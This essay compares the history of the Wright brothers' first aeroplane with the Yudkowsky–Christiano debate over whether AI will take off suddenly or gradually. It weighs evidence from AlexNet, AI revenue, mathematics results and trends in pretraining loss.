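On 23 September Bensinger asked what Christiano had meant by linking the Flyer's unimportance to the small number of people working on it. Bensinger suggested that the Wrights might have had what the investor Peter Thiel calls a *secret*, which is important information that few people have and that gives them an edge. Alternatively, perhaps plenty of people could see that someone might build an aeroplane but also saw that it wouldn't pay, and the Wrights went ahead because they cared about something besides money.

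Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano would allow that the Wright brothers knew a secret, but only because the industry was tiny and the invention was nearly worthless at first. Christiano himself answered that the brothers "knew a bit of stuff", and that making something valuable generally takes a lot of stuff. He doubted that a small discovery would have a large effect because technology usually takes a lot of work, which he considered a strong regularity, and because larger rewards usually attract more workers, which he believed a little less firmly.

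Yudkowsky agreed about the work but thought that, to get a slow takeoff, Christiano also had to assume that the work is extremely expensive, that several groups will spend large sums on it early, and that partial spending brings partial benefits without any large thresholds. In Yudkowsky's experience, a core research team often gains little from growing beyond 50 people. The history of flight supports him at least on the point about thresholds.

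The Wrights acted as though they had a valuable secret. According to WIPO, they withdrew from the open community of flight enthusiasts once they realised that their invention could work and had commercial potential. They applied for a patent on their wing-twisting and rudder system in 1903, and their long break from flying after 1905 was also meant to protect it.

Still, the secret was a small addition to a large body of shared knowledge. Meyer (2013), in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*, describes decades of experiments in many countries by people who exchanged results through letters, clubs, visits and publications. They used the hundreds of aeronautical patents issued before 1900 as sources of information rather than as property. Ingenium's *Sorry, but no, the Wright brothers did not really invent the airplane* surveys, in four instalments, the piloted, powered machines that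 people built or tested before 17 December 1903, including a two-seat flapping machine by a Chicago mason. But few of these experimenters wrote about starting a business, and hardly any had Langley's money. They were a few dozen enthusiasts with workshops, not the kind of industry Christiano had in mind.

In the short run, the financial return from building aeroplanes was too small to attract competitors, as the Army's single purchase suggests. But uncertainty about whether flight was possible probably kept them away at least as much. Meyer dates the new manufacturing industry to the public exhibitions of 1908, where people could see aeroplanes fly. Aeroplanes were still decades from covering their costs through fares, which is evidence against small returns having been the main obstacle. Anyone who judged aviation's prospects in 1903 by the number of people working on it would have badly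 underestimated them.

### Where the field ends

A further objection, from a reader of the published transcripts, is that Christiano's forecast depends on how he defines a field, since he expects jumps where few people work and smooth progress where many do. Heavier-than-air flight was arguably uncrowded when the Wrights came along, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. After any jump, a defender of the theory can define the field so narrowly around the cause that hardly anyone was working in it.

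Christiano answered that when a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will pursue it by many routes, and he expects progress towards it to be mostly gradual whichever route wins. He said the reader's objection would apply just as well to solar panels, rockets or semiconductors, so if it were right, abrupt leaps should be common in large fields, and he thinks they are rare. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it takes the lead, but in a large one, people invest heavily well before that, and an observer can track both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

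Passenger travel fits this description well. The aeroplane could not compete with trains and liners in 1903, attracted substantial investment from about 1914, and overtook them in the 1950s. The 1919 jump in the Atlantic speed record fits less well, though it too was probably foreseeable.

Christiano's rule covers goals that are obviously valuable, but it doesn't identify which route to a goal will matter. Fast travel was plainly valuable in 1903, and railways and shipping lines spent heavily on it, but almost none of that money went into aeroplanes. Someone who watched only the areas where many people were working would have followed locomotives and missed the aeroplane.

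The reader suggested that a new idea often changes the rate of progress without causing a jump in the best results so far, so old trends stop being a good guide. This also describes the Flyer fairly well. Christiano replied that the suggestion was broadly compatible with his own view. In response to the charge of overconfidence, he put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30% by his own economic test, and at perhaps 10 to 20% for the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects.

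Once the terms are clear, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree little about what happened in 1903. Yudkowsky can show that a machine may cross a threshold with no slightly worse version before it, but he has to assume that the first AI to cross one will be powerful enough to matter immediately, which the Flyer was not. Bensinger defended this assumption by arguing that no general law makes first versions weak. In his view, the first aeroplane was weak because of how aeroplanes work. The strength of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can reason across as wide a range of fields as people can, will depend on how general intelligence works. This reasoning seems valid to me, but it means that the evidence for a sudden impact has to come from outside aviation.

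Christiano can point to a delay of decades, during which other people contributed work and money. He assumes that whatever leads to the most powerful AI will already have a large field behind it, and when Yudkowsky later asked whether his view depended on this, he agreed that it did. The Flyer's history can't settle whether that assumption is right, because the plane came out of a bicycle shop, but its successors drew passengers away from ocean liners only after two world wars and half a century of investment.

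## Which moment in AI corresponds to the first flight

Anyone who wants to forecast AI from the history of the aeroplane has to decide which event in AI corresponds to December 1903. Cotra pointed out in the September 2021 exchange that Yudkowsky and Christiano had picked different events.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| The first flight stands for | The arrival of AGI | Something like AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012 |
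| AI since 2012 resembles | Trains, ships and balloons | Aeroplanes in the years after Kitty Hawk |
| The most powerful AI will resemble | The Flyer and its first successors | Airliners, after decades of investment |

Yudkowsky said that a trillion dollars could go into AI research and the decisive system could still be "a weird prototype off to one side". If he is right, the AI industry may be no more useful for predicting AGI than the railways were for predicting the aeroplane. AI companies might earn a great deal or very little before AGI arrives.

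Christiano's choice leads to more specific predictions. On his view, the feeble prototype is already in the past, so AI should become steadily more useful, revenue and investment should rise, and single inventions should matter less as the field grows. He said that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever idea that helped as much as quadrupling the computing power. The 2017 paper that introduced transformers, the network design behind modern language models, seemed to cut the computing needed for translation by a factor of 10 to 100, which he counted against his view.

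Cotra's "something like" is imprecise, and she also suggested GPT-1, an early language model, and the Go program AlphaGo as possible equivalents of the Wright Flyer. Counting from AlexNet, 2026 corresponds to 1917, when warring countries were building aeroplanes by the thousand. Starting instead from GPT-1, released in 2018, moves the equivalent year back to 1911, before the first airline.

### AlexNet as the Flyer

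AlexNet became known through the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The best program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, and in 2011 every team got at least 25% wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, built at the University of Toronto, got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this three years ahead of the trend in the raw error rate, four years ahead on the logarithm of that rate, and six on its reciprocal. AI Impacts prefers the last two measures because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. All three figures are rough because there were only two earlier years of data, but they are all well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

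The result still surprised the field. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, as saying that before the project "people did not believe in data". AlexNet was also the first entrant to beat a beginner-level human benchmark, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. AlexNet resembles the Flyer fairly closely because both improved modestly on existing records and showed specialists a better way to make progress.

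This resemblance doesn't support Christiano's argument as much as he needs. Many technologies start with an unimpressive first version, so AlexNet could correspond to the Wright Flyer for image recognition but not for AGI. Yudkowsky expected AGI to take at least one more big insight, and perhaps as many as four.

### Whether other inventions are evidence about AGI

Bensinger thought the strength of the first AGI would depend on how general intelligence works, so he saw little use in studying the first telescope or steam engine. Humans have already used general intelligence to take over the world, so a forecaster who knows that a new machine has it should stop asking how often new machines take over. Bensinger compared asking that question to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

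Shah agreed that details can outweigh a base rate, but he didn't think anyone had the right details yet. Without counting cases, he started from an illustrative probability of about 5%, which is what a forecaster would get if nuclear weapons were the one technology in twenty with an enormous immediate effect. He thought nuclear weapons deserved a higher estimate in advance because they relied on new physics, whereas nobody would have expected anything special when ordinary bombs first became big enough to demolish a football stadium. He saw no reason to think that the human brain is a different kind of thing from existing neural networks, so he treated AGI like the bigger ordinary bomb.

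Richard Ngo, another researcher in the chat, thought history could help even if intelligence has nothing in common with bridges or ships. It shows how rarely people make great leaps of insight, and may show that they tend to overrate new technology. Bensinger answered that neither fact would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the power of a nuclear bomb. He seems right about the power of AGI, but Ngo's point about rare leaps is still relevant to how AGI is likely to arrive.

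Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely sided with Christiano, relied heavily on that rarity in his argument. He already expected progress to speed up enormously once AI began improving AI, with no new principle required. Adding a sudden algorithmic leap with no weaker predecessors means assuming a "separate, additional miracle" at exactly the same time, and he thought forecasters should consider the scenario much less likely for that reason. This objection is only partly fair to Yudkowsky, who thinks the leap would start the rapid improvement. In that case the timing is no coincidence, although the leap itself may still be unlikely.

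The answer depends largely on whether AGI will be a larger and better version of present-day AI. In 2026 the leading laboratories were betting that it would be. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most current methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and has a stake in that process. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues instead that language models will fall short of superintelligence. He expects a different, more brain-like method to go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly, with a small team and little computing power. In that case, that jump would correspond to the first flight, and the language-model industry would correspond to the railways.

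### The chain reaction

Christiano had argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops have thresholds, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes, so one split leads to an average of *k*ⁿ splits in the *n*th round.

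At *k* = 0.999, each round is slightly smaller than the last, and a single split leads to about 1,000 in total before the chain dies out. At *k* = 1.001, each round is slightly larger, and after 10,000 rounds the reaction is about 22,000 times its original size. A tiny difference between two reactors can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. For AI, *k* would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

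Christiano answered that if some AI could transform itself in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month, and would have gone first. The reactor gives him some support, because growth just above the threshold is slow. At *k* = 1.001 the reaction takes 693 rounds to double, whereas at *k* = 1.1 it takes about seven. Crossing the threshold changes the eventual outcome completely but the speed only slightly. How sudden the change looks depends on how long a round lasts and how fast *k* keeps rising, and we can't infer either for AI from the reactor.

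Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needing two years to transform itself would come before one needing two hours, but he doubted that it would come more than two years earlier. If the gap is shorter than that, the fast AI finishes first. Christiano guessed that the time needed might halve every year, in which case going from two years to two hours would take about 13 years.

Christiano did expect growth to speed up near the end. In his picture, AI output doubles about once a year while people do the research. AI takes over the research when it can improve itself about as fast as people can improve it, and the next doublings take six months, then three, and so on. Together, these shorter doublings take only a year, so even Christiano's gradual version ends very fast.

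He said one sign of this process would be AI that doubled the speed of AI research as a whole. In a July 2026 entry in *Notes*, a list of short research updates from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, Thomas Kwa argued that Anthropic's researchers may individually have passed that mark. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa reckoned this meant each researcher's productivity had more than doubled. The field as a whole would speed up by less if it also had to wait for experiments and chips. Another METR note from that month discusses a model of whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself, meaning whether *k* is above one.

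### Codex and the money

OpenAI released Codex, a code-writing model, in the summer of 2021. Christiano's rough forecast was that its value might climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2022, it would reach $80 million in 2025 and $160 million in 2026.

In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release. That is about 12 times what Christiano's forecast implied for Codex, and it came from a single rival product. The comparison is a little unfair, since Christiano was talking about one company's technology and said "maybe". Still, growing from $10 million to $1 billion in three years means more than quadrupling every year, and he had expected doubling. His miss does little to support Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky had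 said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

The wider industry also grew faster than forecast. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion in July. In 2021, Christiano said that no AI laboratory was close to paying for itself and that he expected the value of AI to rise across many industries.

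This revenue is the best evidence since 2021 for Christiano's mapping, because AI well short of the world-changing kind he has in mind has become a large business with several competitors. The business also developed far faster than in aviation, where the first airline opened ten years after the Flyer and lasted only a few months. Yudkowsky's mapping is consistent with the revenue but doesn't predict it.

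### Mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually recorded odds on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's view of AI progress, because he had thought the result at least twice as likely as Christiano had.

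They had also discussed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to cause such growth before it ended the world. He gave the proof a 40% chance of coming first if the end of the world was about five years away, and 65% if it was further off. The hypothesis was still open when they spoke. AI solved it in November 2026, after years of world output growing by about 3% a year. This favors Yudkowsky again, but the probability he gave was at most about twice Christiano's. He had also warned that mathematics might be unusually easy to attack with methods still far from AGI.

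The Riemann proof is one of many recent results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder took the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most and found that 32 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. At the old rate, the past six months' work would have taken more than 34 years, so mathematics is at least 33 years ahead of its trend.

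This easily passes AI Impacts' ten-year mark, but it is a change of rate rather than a jump, because no single advance produced it. Each solution added only about a year's worth of progress at the earlier rate. The pace rose from less than one problem a year to the equivalent of 64 a year.

The underlying ability may have risen more smoothly than the count of solved problems. An AI that can complete most of a proof adds nothing to the count until it can complete the whole proof. Steady improvement could produce many solutions suddenly once it reached the level that many open problems require, much as steady gains in range produced the Atlantic record of 1919. Yudkowsky can point to the sudden solutions and Christiano to the steady improvement, so the count fits both mappings.

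### Bends in the trend

Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of ability. The better a model predicts text it has not seen, the lower its loss. In November 2026 Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models, and Cotra, who now works at METR, analysed them with colleagues there. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

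Nine months at the new rate brings as much progress as a little over five years at the old one, which would put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend by November. That lead is too small to count as a discontinuity, and it built up over months. However, the METR analysis joins two straight lines at a bend, so it would not show a small jump there.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and used the computing power it had accumulated. If so, the trend before 2026 was unusually slow, and part of the bend is OpenAI catching up. This would fit Christiano's view, since it requires no great new idea.

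Loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two broader indices of ability don't show the same break, according to a METR note of December 2026 reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

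Progress on other measures had sped up earlier. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months but has doubled about every three and a half months for models released since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of its four measures showed no change in pace, possibly because that measure allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

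Yudkowsky expected progress to jump above its trend occasionally, when someone found an algorithm as important as the transformer, while Christiano expected the gains from such discoveries to shrink. Reasoning models seem to support Yudkowsky's view, but within the same few months developers also began using much more computing power for each answer and more for later training, so the gain is hard to credit to one idea.

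The best candidate for an actual jump is Anthropic's Mythos, a model family larger than its predecessors. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and suspects a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This pattern would match AI Impacts' observation that jumps often begin faster trends, but the evidence for it is a few data points and guesses about which unnamed models they represent.

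World output, the quantity in Christiano's test, has neither jumped nor departed from its trend. To double in four years, it would have to grow about 19% a year, and the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning is about a tenth of 1% of the world economy. If AI becomes better than people at nearly everything while the economy is still growing at 3%, Yudkowsky will have chosen the better moment for the first flight, however much the AI companies earned beforehand.
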